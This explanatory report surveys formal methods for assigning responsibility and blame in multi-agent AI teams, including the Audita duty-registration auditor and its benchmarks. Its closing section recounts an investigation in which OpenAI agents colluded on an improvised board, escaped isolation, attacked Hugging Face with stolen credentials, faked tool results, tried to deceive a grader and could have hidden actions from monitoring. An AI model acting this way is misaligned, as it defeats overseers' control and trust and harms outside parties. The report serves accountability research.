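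Suppose an eligibility agent in the team without a checker knows that one purchase date in 100 is false. Its degree of blame for a wrong refund is 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.005. If someone had warned it that half of the dates were corrupted, its degree of blame would rise to 0.25.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, also consider what it would have cost to act differently. They start from an earlier definition for a single agent, which compares what the agent did with each alternative:

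`blameworthiness = δ · (N − extra cost)/N`

δ is how much more likely the agent thought its own action made the outcome, compared with the alternative. N determines how heavily cost counts. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative. If the checker believed that its silence would block the payment, δ is 0 and so is its blameworthiness, even though its degree of responsibility is 1.

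The calculation can also use the beliefs an agent should have had, as it would for a drunk driver who felt safe. This is probably better for language-model agents, because the auditor then only has to find out whether anyone told the checker how the paying agent treats silence.

This definition gives strange results for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die. No fisherman thought holding back would make much difference, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0, yet the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blameworthiness from what its members could have achieved by coordinating and how hard coordinating would have been. The group is very blameworthy if the fishermen could easily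 have agreed on fines, but not if no two of them spoke the same language.

The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members. It is the only method that distributes the full amount, does not depend on the members' names, and never reduces a member's share when that member contributes more to the blameworthiness of every subgroup.

In one example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. One of the five thought every other member had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise these chances by pressuring each other. Based on her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her own vote had cost 500 instead of 2,000, hers would have been 0.120. Even a member who voted yes has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have pressured the others.

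Some philosophers doubt that blame can always be divided like this. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a fixed contribution by each.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent may fail at its part of a longer task because another agent didn't do the work it depended on. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) accounts for this by modelling a plan as a set of tasks, each with an assigned agent and conditions that must hold before it can start. An agent performs its task if the conditions hold and it is willing. If fixing the plan would take k changes and an agent controls m of them, that agent's degree of responsibility is m/k.

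In a version of Alechina and colleagues' road-building example, one contractor has to prepare the ground and later surface the road, and another has to lay cables in between. The first contractor does neither job, so the cable layer cannot start. If the cable layer was willing to work, its degree of responsibility is 0 and the first contractor's is 1. If it would not have turned up even with the ground prepared, its degree is 1/3 and the first contractor's is 2/3. Nobody can observe which is true, so Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence to the contrary.

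The refund team would face the same question if the orchestrator never forwarded a case to the checker. On this presumption, the checker gets no blame for the missing verdict. If the checker had ignored one case in 50 in the past, its degree of blame would be 1/50 × 1/2, or 0.01.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide blame for a team's overall performance instead of a single failure. The total is the difference between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it can expect from its actual behaviour. They prove that no method can satisfy all four of these conditions:

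- The blame adds up to the total loss.
- Agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- An agent gets no blame if correcting it would never help, whoever else the auditor corrects.
- An agent never gets more blame for changing its behaviour in a way that improves the team's result, if the others stay the same.

The Shapley value violates the last condition. Suppose a checker can either trust another agent's amounts or recompute them all, which is slow, and the team's results are:

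| | Checker trusts | Checker recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| Careless amounts | 0 | 2 |
| Careful amounts | 10 | 6 |

The amounts were in fact prepared carelessly. If the checker trusts them, correcting the checker adds 2 to the team's result when the auditor corrects it first, and nothing when the auditor corrects the other agent first. The checker's blame is the average, 1. If the checker recomputes the amounts, correcting it adds nothing when the auditor corrects it first, and 4 when the auditor corrects the other agent first, so its blame is 2. Recomputing the amounts therefore improves the team's result but doubles the checker's blame. A shop that retrained or replaced agents based on these blame scores would discourage them from making up for each other's weaknesses.

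Blaming each agent for whatever it could have improved alone avoids this problem but creates others. In one of Triantafyllou and colleagues' tests, four agents all chose the wrong action. This method assigned each agent blame for the whole loss when one correct choice would have been enough, and assigned no blame when at least two were necessary. Their own method, average participation, never distributes more than the total loss, but it often leaves part of the loss unassigned. It also satisfies only a weaker version of the last condition.

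An auditor who has seen only a few traces must also estimate how the agents usually behave. In the experiments, treating the best estimate as certain typically gave an agent too much blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. This protects agents from excessive blame, but it leaves more of the loss unexplained as the evidence becomes more uncertain.

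All these calculations can become slow. Alechina and colleagues prove that computing degrees for team plans is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast for every large plan. The calculation is easy when there is only one way to make each step possible, because the auditor then only has to count the failed tasks. The Shapley formula needs a result for every possible group of agents, which means 64 groups for the six-agent refund team and more than a billion for a team of 30. Each group may require many reruns.

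### When nobody is responsible

A responsibility gap exists when a group caused harm but no member meets the conditions for being responsible. Van De Putte, cited in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), calls this the "problem of no hands". Whether there is a gap depends on which conditions are used. If 90 other fishermen would have to stop overfishing before one fisherman's choice mattered, each fisherman has a degree of responsibility of 1/91, so each bears some responsibility. But no fisherman is responsible if the condition is that a person could have prevented the harm alone.

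The two eligibility agents don't meet it either if one "eligible" report is enough for payment. If the shop had required both reports, either agent could have stopped the payment. Whoever chose the one-report rule may therefore have higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for creating a situation in which nobody is responsible for the harm. This could be a person, or an agent if the orchestrator made up the rule while the team was running.

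Requiring both reports closes the gap, but if both are wrong, the two agents share responsibility. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that two agents can avoid sharing responsibility only if one of them decides alone. With more than two, the agents must elect one agent to decide alone.

If the shop followed this advice and let a single eligibility agent decide, it would always know which agent to examine after a wrong report, but one error would be enough to cause a wrong payment. Requiring two reports from agents that use different sources would probably be better for the shop, even though both agents would share responsibility when both were wrong.

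## What does an audit gain from duties registered in advance?

Each of the two eligibility agents has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the 900-dollar refund, although both compared the dates exactly as their duty required. The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on whether an agent did its duty. With Audita, a system by Du and Chen, the team's operator registers each agent's duties before work starts, in a form that a program can check. After an incident, Audita calculates who caused the harm and checks separately who broke a duty.

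Du and Chen designed the method for factories and warehouses in which language models command robots. If a robot injures someone, the robot's vendor, the supplier of the algorithm, the operator and the insurer all have reason to blame someone else. The method also suits a refund team, because the operator defines what counts as harm. In the simulated factory, harm can mean that a robot comes within half a metre of a person. The shop could define it as a refund to a customer who wasn't entitled to one.

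### From a signed message to a verdict

Every message in Audita has five parts:

`m = (a, π, C, φ, σ)`

Here a is the author, π is the content, C lists the earlier messages the author acted on, φ is the effect the author promises, and σ is the author's signature. The paying agent would cite the orchestrator's instruction in its message and promise that 900 dollars will leave the account. The system rejects any command without citations, and recipients sign for what they receive. A recorder then seals the messages in batches, using hashes as described earlier.

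In Audita, the author of a message signs a statement that an earlier message led to it. With an ordinary log, an auditor can see which message came first but has to guess whether it led to the later one.

After an incident, Audita works in four stages:

1. It follows the citations back from the harm and drops every message whose promised effect did not occur or did not contribute to the harm. If the checker approved the refund a minute after the money had gone, the approval drops out here.
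2. It looks for causes among the remaining messages, using Halpern's 2015 definition, and calculates each agent's degree of responsibility. If an agent had a registered duty to act and did nothing, the omission can be a cause too. An agent that only passed on what it received is marked as a "conduit".
3. It reruns the events without each suspected cause or, for an omission, with the missing action put in. If the harm does not become less likely by a set margin, Audita does not report the cause.
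4. It gives a verdict on each agent under four headings: which duties it had, whether it breached them, whether it was a cause, and how serious the harm was.

The headings come from the law of negligence, where a breach of duty does not always cause the harm that follows. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor sent a man home without examining him, although the man had been vomiting since drinking some tea. He died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The hospital had breached its duty of care, but the court held it not liable because an antidote would almost certainly have come too late.

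Audita calls an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and was also a cause. If the checker could have consulted only the database with the false date, it would have approved the refund anyway, so its breach, like the hospital's, was not a cause. The eligibility agents contributed to the payment but breached no duty.

### What Du and Chen prove

A dishonest agent can make an innocent one a real cause of harm. Suppose one agent computes refunds and another pays them. Whenever the paying agent receives an amount, it sends the money to the wrong account and cites the message as its reason. The theft would not have happened without the message, so the innocent agent has a degree of responsibility of 1, and an honest rerun confirms this. Du and Chen prove that Audita still never finds an agent culpable if that agent kept its duties.

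Du and Chen allow a duty to depend only on what the agent itself sent or failed to send and on the information it had received, so nothing another agent does can turn dutiful conduct into a breach. They tested two attacks on an innocent agent in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent agent's degree rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable. Audita could also identify the attacker by comparing what the agents did with a declared standard of conduct.

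Another theorem concerns deleted evidence. Suppose two agents each gave an order that was enough to cause the harm, so each has a degree of 1/2, and someone deletes one of the orders. Based on the remaining record, the other agent might have been the only cause. Audita therefore reports that agent's degree as a range from 1/2 to 1, and flags the missing message and its author. A culprit who deletes evidence can create uncertainty but cannot fully clear itself. In 450 tests with deleted messages, the range always included the true degree. Forged messages had no effect on the signed record, but in an unsigned copy they caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 tests.

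The third result limits what any auditor can do with only the record. Suppose an agent fulfils all its duties but makes an honest mistake that causes harm. No standard can guarantee both that dutiful agents are never condemned and that every harmful error is caught, because this agent would have to be both cleared and condemned. An auditor who could recognise every wrong answer from the record alone would in effect have solved the team's task.

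The false purchase date is such a case, because nothing in the record distinguishes the eligibility agents' reports from correct ones. The shop could still have its agents vouch for the truth of their reports, but Audita could not accept this as a duty, because checking it requires information from outside the record.

### Tests on a team of language models

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers computed answers, an aggregator had a registered duty to combine them by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. They planted faults in three sets of 480 cases and compared the degrees of responsibility each method assigned with the true ones, where an error of 0 means a perfect match.

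| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge reading the whole trace | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers (deployable version) | 0.159 |

The Shapley method comes from *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). A company could use the deployable version of Audita because it doesn't need an answer key, which nobody has for real work. It did slightly better than the version with the key because that version reported a breach when a solver reasoned consistently but reached a wrong answer. Such a solver has breached no duty and is not culpable under the true degrees.

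Du and Chen report that a solver and the aggregator jointly caused 95% to 98% of incidents, but their counts for the three sets (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give a range of 91% to 98%. They had expected few incidents to have more than one cause. In almost every incident, the aggregator could have prevented the wrong result by doing its duty.

Du and Chen also looked for silent duty-holders in the failed runs of the Who&When benchmark. In 58.7% of the traces, an agent other than the labelled culprit, with a role such as verifier or orchestrator, stayed silent through the decisive error. They inferred these duties from the role names, so the figure measures how often an agent might have been expected to step in, not how often one broke a stated rule.

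### Accidents without a culprit

Their second test, CulpaBench, consists of more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated factory. Du and Chen based most of the incident types on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of the records contained harm with two causes that were each sufficient on their own, so they took that type from legal and philosophical writing. To find the true causes, they reran the simulation with different commands removed. Audita made no errors on any of the main types, while the judges' average error was 0.30 to 0.34.

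In 300 of the incidents, no agent had caused the harm. Audita blamed nobody, but the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) similarly found that agents reporting a problem left its origin blank in only 0.2% to 0.3% of reports, although they were allowed to. When a document was missing from work passed along a chain of agents, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in 95% of cases, wherever the omission had occurred.

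Judges also struggled when the agent at fault had done nothing. In 74 incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because no agent had sent the order to halt it. Every command that the agents did send complied with their duties. Judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the silent agent among the candidates. Audita blamed only the agent that should have sent the order, but it had an advantage because someone had registered that duty.

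### Same messages, different verdicts

In one CulpaBench incident, two controllers each order a robot to speed up, and either order alone is enough to cause a collision. Both orders take effect, so each controller has a degree of 1/2. In another incident, the controllers send exactly the same messages, but the equipment that should carry out the second order is locked, so the first controller has a degree of 1 and the second has 0.

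A judge that reads only the messages has to give the same verdict on both incidents, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Audita can distinguish them because it checks whether each promised effect occurred. A supplement to the paper gives a different explanation, which is that a dispatcher cites both controllers in one incident but only the first in the other. In both explanations, the auditor has evidence besides the text of the messages. If all the evidence were the same, no method could tell the incidents apart. In the shop, the orchestrator's citations would show whether it had acted on one eligibility report or on both.

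### How much of the advantage is built in?

Audita is scored against degrees of responsibility that come from the same theory it applies, so its scores don't show whether that theory divides responsibility well. On CulpaBench, Du and Chen calculated the true degrees with separate code, so the perfect scores are good evidence that the program has no serious bugs.

The finding about joint causes has the same weakness. Failing to act counts as a cause only if the agent had a registered duty to act, so the aggregator appears in nearly every incident partly because Du and Chen gave it a duty. Audita's worse performance without duties is also unsurprising, since the degrees it had to match depended on the duties.

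The judges were at a disadvantage too. They used the formats from Who&When, which allow only one culprit, so even a judge that reasoned perfectly could not report two causes. A fairer comparison would have given a language model the duties and asked it to assign a degree to every agent. Shapley values had a lower error than Audita when the team ran on the smallest model (0.041 against 0.111), but Audita did better on the two larger models.

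Who&When provides a more independent test, because its labels come from human experts. Its traces cannot be rerun or checked for signatures, so Du and Chen used a reduced version of Audita that only reads the text. This version named the right agent in 40.8% of traces, while judges running the same model did so in 41.3% to 51.1%. Registered duties and reruns may well improve an audit, but this benchmark cannot test whether they do.

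The most useful result may be that fixing one thing on the basis of Audita's verdict prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as a random fix. This result does not depend on anyone's theory of responsibility. Unfortunately, there was no comparison with a repair that a judge had suggested.

### Reruns, hidden channels and stolen keys

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, and the first is that the auditor can rerun the team exactly. This is difficult with language models, even at settings that should remove all randomness. A server usually processes several requests together, and the lengths of the other requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change a word and then everything after it. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) varied the other requests and found that the outputs for the same request agreed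 only 52.59% of the time.

One way to make exact reruns possible is to keep the layout of the calculation fixed for any request that someone may need to reproduce. One version of this method gave identical outputs in every test and was less than 1% slower than ordinary processing. The method works only if the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. A shop that runs its own models could therefore reproduce its outputs exactly, but it would have to preserve the whole setup until the audit.

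An organization that rents a model over the internet has to rely on statistics. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) measures how often a rerun repeats the recorded actions instead of assuming that it will. In one example, an agent issues a refund because a customer's message contains a hidden instruction. If the auditor has the agent redo an early step, the agent also redoes every later step, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a fresh decision would still have changed the outcome.

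For rented models, Audita runs the team n times with the suspected cause and n times without it. It reports the cause only if

`observed fall in risk ≥ δ + 2·√(ln(4/α)/(2n))`

where δ is the smallest effect that the operator cares about and α is the accepted chance of a false report. If α is 5% and n is 100, the share of runs with a wrong refund has to fall by δ plus about 30 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each kind, it has to fall by δ plus about 9 points. Audita would therefore miss many smaller causes unless the shop paid for thousands of reruns.

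The second assumption is that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside those messages, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita did not wrongly blame anyone as a result. In the shop, a shared database would be an obvious channel for unrecorded influence. The citations may be another weak point, because they are an agent's own account of why it acted, and language models often get such accounts wrong. If the orchestrator fails to cite a report that influenced it, Audita may clear the report's author. The shop could reduce this risk by having its software cite everything an agent has read.

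The third assumption is that nobody steals an agent's signing key. A thief could sign messages that breach the agent's duties, and Audita would find the agent culpable.

The time Audita takes to analyse an incident roughly doubles with each additional possible cause. It took about one second with eight causes and about a minute with 14, which is fast enough for a team of six. Du and Chen have so far tested the system only in simulations and on mathematics problems, and it cannot handle harm that builds up gradually rather than occurring at a definite moment.

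### Who writes the duties?

When Du and Chen changed the duty standard but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents. They conclude that a verdict should always be accompanied by the standard used to reach it. The refund example shows how easily a change of standard can change the verdict. The table assumes that the checker would have noticed the false date if it had reviewed the case.

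| Registered duties | Eligibility agents | Checker | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare dates with the policy, give a verdict within ten minutes, pay only after approval | involved, not culpable | culpable | culpable |
| The same, but confirm purchase dates with a second source | culpable | culpable | culpable |
| The first set, but ten minutes of silence count as approval | involved, not culpable | culpable | involved, not culpable |

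A company that supplies the paying agent would prefer the last set, and could defend it as a sensible way to avoid delays. Duties can therefore be drafted to shift blame. The theorem that protects dutiful agents does not prevent this, because it applies to any set of duties, however unfair. An agent with no duties can never be culpable, and a checker that must reply within one second may be constantly in breach. The ADOPT protocol described earlier offers some protection, because it holds agents responsible only for goals they have accepted and lets them state in advance what they need to achieve those goals.

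Even people with no stake in the result disagree about the right standard. Burgess (2026) starts from the principle, in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, that no agent can make promises on behalf of another. Whoever receives a result can refuse it, and is therefore responsible for accepting it. If a tool returns false information, the agent using it should reject that information. On this view, the eligibility agents are at fault for trusting the database. Under the contracts of Xiao and colleagues, they would not be at fault, because they are entitled to assume that the data is accurate. Burgess's principle seems too harsh for an agent that had no way to check the date, but it would give the shop a reason to provide a way.

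The stronger party to a contract may set an agent's duties in its own favour. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, many suppliers' standard terms make the customer bear the loss if an agent authorises a wrong payment, even if the customer configured the agent correctly. A supplier that can get customers to accept such terms could probably also get them to accept a list of duties that suits the supplier.

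The wording of a duty affects whether agents follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that some models obeyed a rule in at least 90% of cases when it was phrased as a command, whatever they were told about enforcement. Others weighed the rule against costs, deadlines and what the user wanted. A customer that phrases a duty weakly may therefore get more breaches and blame them on the supplier's agent. Models can also exploit vague wording. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), models with a goal of their own, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible, interpreted ambiguous requests to suit that goal. If an agent interpreted a registered duty this way, Audita would find no breach.

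Audita can also judge an agent by what a reasonable agent would have done, which might catch some loopholes and unfair drafting. But someone has to define a reasonable agent beforehand, in terms that a program can check. Courts can decide what was reasonable after the event. In 1932, a US appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a gale. Tugs did not customarily carry radios then, but the court held that it was unreasonable for these two not to have them.

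The shop can at least test a proposed set of duties before agreeing to it. It could take a few dozen past refunds that went wrong and compare who would have been culpable under its own draft and under the supplier's. If the supplier's agent is never culpable under the supplier's draft, the shop should ask for changes.

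## What did investigators learn from auditing an organisation the agents had formed themselves?

An operator can register duties only for a team it knows about. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began working together, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

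### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in parallel. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

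The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs unintentionally cannot be broken through the specified weakness. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store and left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board. They had also broken out of their isolation and falsified some records of their own actions.

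Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received a perfect score. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the grader they believed in, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how that grader worked.

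### Coordinators, recruiters and vetoes

About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share of agents could be between about 15% and 50%.

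Agents other than the coordinator sent most of the assignments, and the attack on Hugging Face had its own coordinators, who sorted participants into "lanes". The original coordinator contributed some assignments to the attack but seems to have given up when they produced no results.

Some agents worked as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might produce information for the others. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to go ahead, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would help hundreds, and added "please honor commit". The first agent reasoned that its gut was against running the experiment but fairness was in favour, and concluded that it would keep its word, though Wijk and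 colleagues are not certain that it did.

This was a social commitment in the sense used earlier, with a known debtor and a promised result. The creditor is harder to identify because the agent referred in its reasoning to obeying "the collective". It is therefore unclear who could have released the agent from its promise.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. HOLD meant that others should leave something alone, and VETO blocked a proposal. Some shared files had an owner, and only the owner was allowed to change them. Once, such a file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how a colleague had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

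Another agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A colleague vetoed the email because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the agent dropped the idea. The colleague was apparently the same agent that had found the login details used in the attack.

The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it doubted whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

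Because anyone could post under any name, agents sometimes impersonated one another, at least once by accident. On 13 July some began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

No design document specified any of these roles or rules, and OpenAI had given each agent a task to solve alone. But OpenAI trains its models to delegate work through an official tool, and after the incident it found that some had also learned during training to improvise their own channels, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. One of its researchers suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed requests from strangers.

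In another case, OpenAI agents turned a German-language wiki into a place to exchange ways of evading restrictions and hiding what they did, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, which cites Reuters.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. They started with about 80 transcripts and part of the board. Late on the last day of the first visit, they received the full board, with about 1.2 million entries. More than a million of these were fragments of about 5,900 files, and only about 63,000 were identifiable messages. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the writer's reasoning.

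By the second visit, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they traced only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

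For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. Together with the earlier ones, this made about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' reasoning. The investigators drew another 100 messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
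| Did not find the agent | 1 |

The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages on the board. They also concluded that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity, because many had gaps or ended early. The first figure is slightly optimistic, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%. The test also did not cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the software store, but the investigators did not check this estimate carefully.

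The extra transcripts changed the findings considerably. The word "PHASEONE" appeared all over the board, and the investigators first took it for a phase of some large project. They didn't discover until their third visit that it usually referred to the coordinator. Cotra said they learned how the agents organised themselves only on their last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a republished New York Times report. An audit that ended after two days would have missed the coordinator, the most important member of the organisation.

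The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped but not when it took each action. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. But the worst was off by about nine hours, and errors are most likely where an agent rarely saw a clock. Anyone trying to establish which of two agents had an idea first would have to allow for these errors.

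Some records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, an agent had faked the result of a tool call. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Their search missed several cases they knew about from other evidence, so the true share is probably higher.

This appears to contradict OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the logging software accurately recorded a false result, but an auditor would still be reading an incorrect account of what the agent had done.

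### An auditor that had taken part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents often worked in large groups, with subagents of their own. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

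The analysis agents searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour. One search was for agents that had tried to warn a human. It returned ten results, of which the investigators considered only three to six genuine. In each of these, the agent had thought about warning someone but had not done so. One agent noticed exposed login details but reasoned that reporting them was not its task.

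Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes by the analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The Indian Express quotes Wijk as calling the AI analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

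GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the events it was analysing. The investigators did not catch it lying but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They believe a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but say an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

The risk from using GPT-5.6 Sol varies by finding. If an analysis agent names the transcript and the action that produced a message, a person can look it up. Summaries of what agents wanted are much harder to check. For example, an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help the others. The investigators did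 not have time to check these labels carefully. The labels also depend on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may leave out some of their motives.

A model from a different company could have reread a random sample of the transcripts. It might also have made mistakes, but it would have had less in common with the agents under investigation. A person could then have concentrated on the cases where the two models disagreed.

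### Who set the terms?

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded the improvised boards that agents had used since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

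OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They stated that it had not, except where noted in the text.

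Shortly before the investigation, METR had proposed what outside investigators of such incidents should be able to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the requirements, which can be compared with what the investigators received:

| METR's proposal | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had locked away the research model, even from its own researchers |
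| See complete transcripts | Nearly complete for one week, by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

Without the research model, the investigators could not test any of their explanations. For instance, they could not find out whether the agents would have formed the same organisation if every task had been solvable.

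Some of the criticism came from close to the investigation. In the report republished by The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said the investigation had covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part, because the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was better evidence of how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that AI companies could give outsiders access to their systems, as the nuclear and aircraft industries do even though they also protect their intellectual property.

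Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This pressure influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts early on, and they consider the investigation an excellent precedent. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would use what it had learned to improve its support for future investigations.

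The extra visits address the complaint about time and data well, because OpenAI kept supplying material when the investigators showed that something was missing. The complaint about scope remains, because OpenAI still decided which dates and questions the investigators could examine, and it could have refused to let them return.

Deeper access can come with less freedom to report. The Straits Times' later article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate review in which METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documents, and they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Insider adds that only an estimated 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was subject to monitoring. OpenAI received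 a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### What other audits would have missed

An output audit would have detected the break-in. Hugging Face noticed it and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in the attack over two and a half days. But most of the agents' earlier work aimed to deceive the grader and had no effect outside OpenAI. The agents' submitted answers would not have revealed much either, because many of the most important agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably before they could submit anything.

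An output audit could also have led OpenAI to fix the wrong problem. In the sample of 100 agents, about 60% seemed to be trying mainly to understand the grader, and only about 30% seemed to be mainly after the test's solutions or other agents' transcripts. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions. Hiding the solutions better would not have addressed the more common aim. Telling the agents how their work would be graded, or giving them a way to report that a task was impossible, might have helped more.

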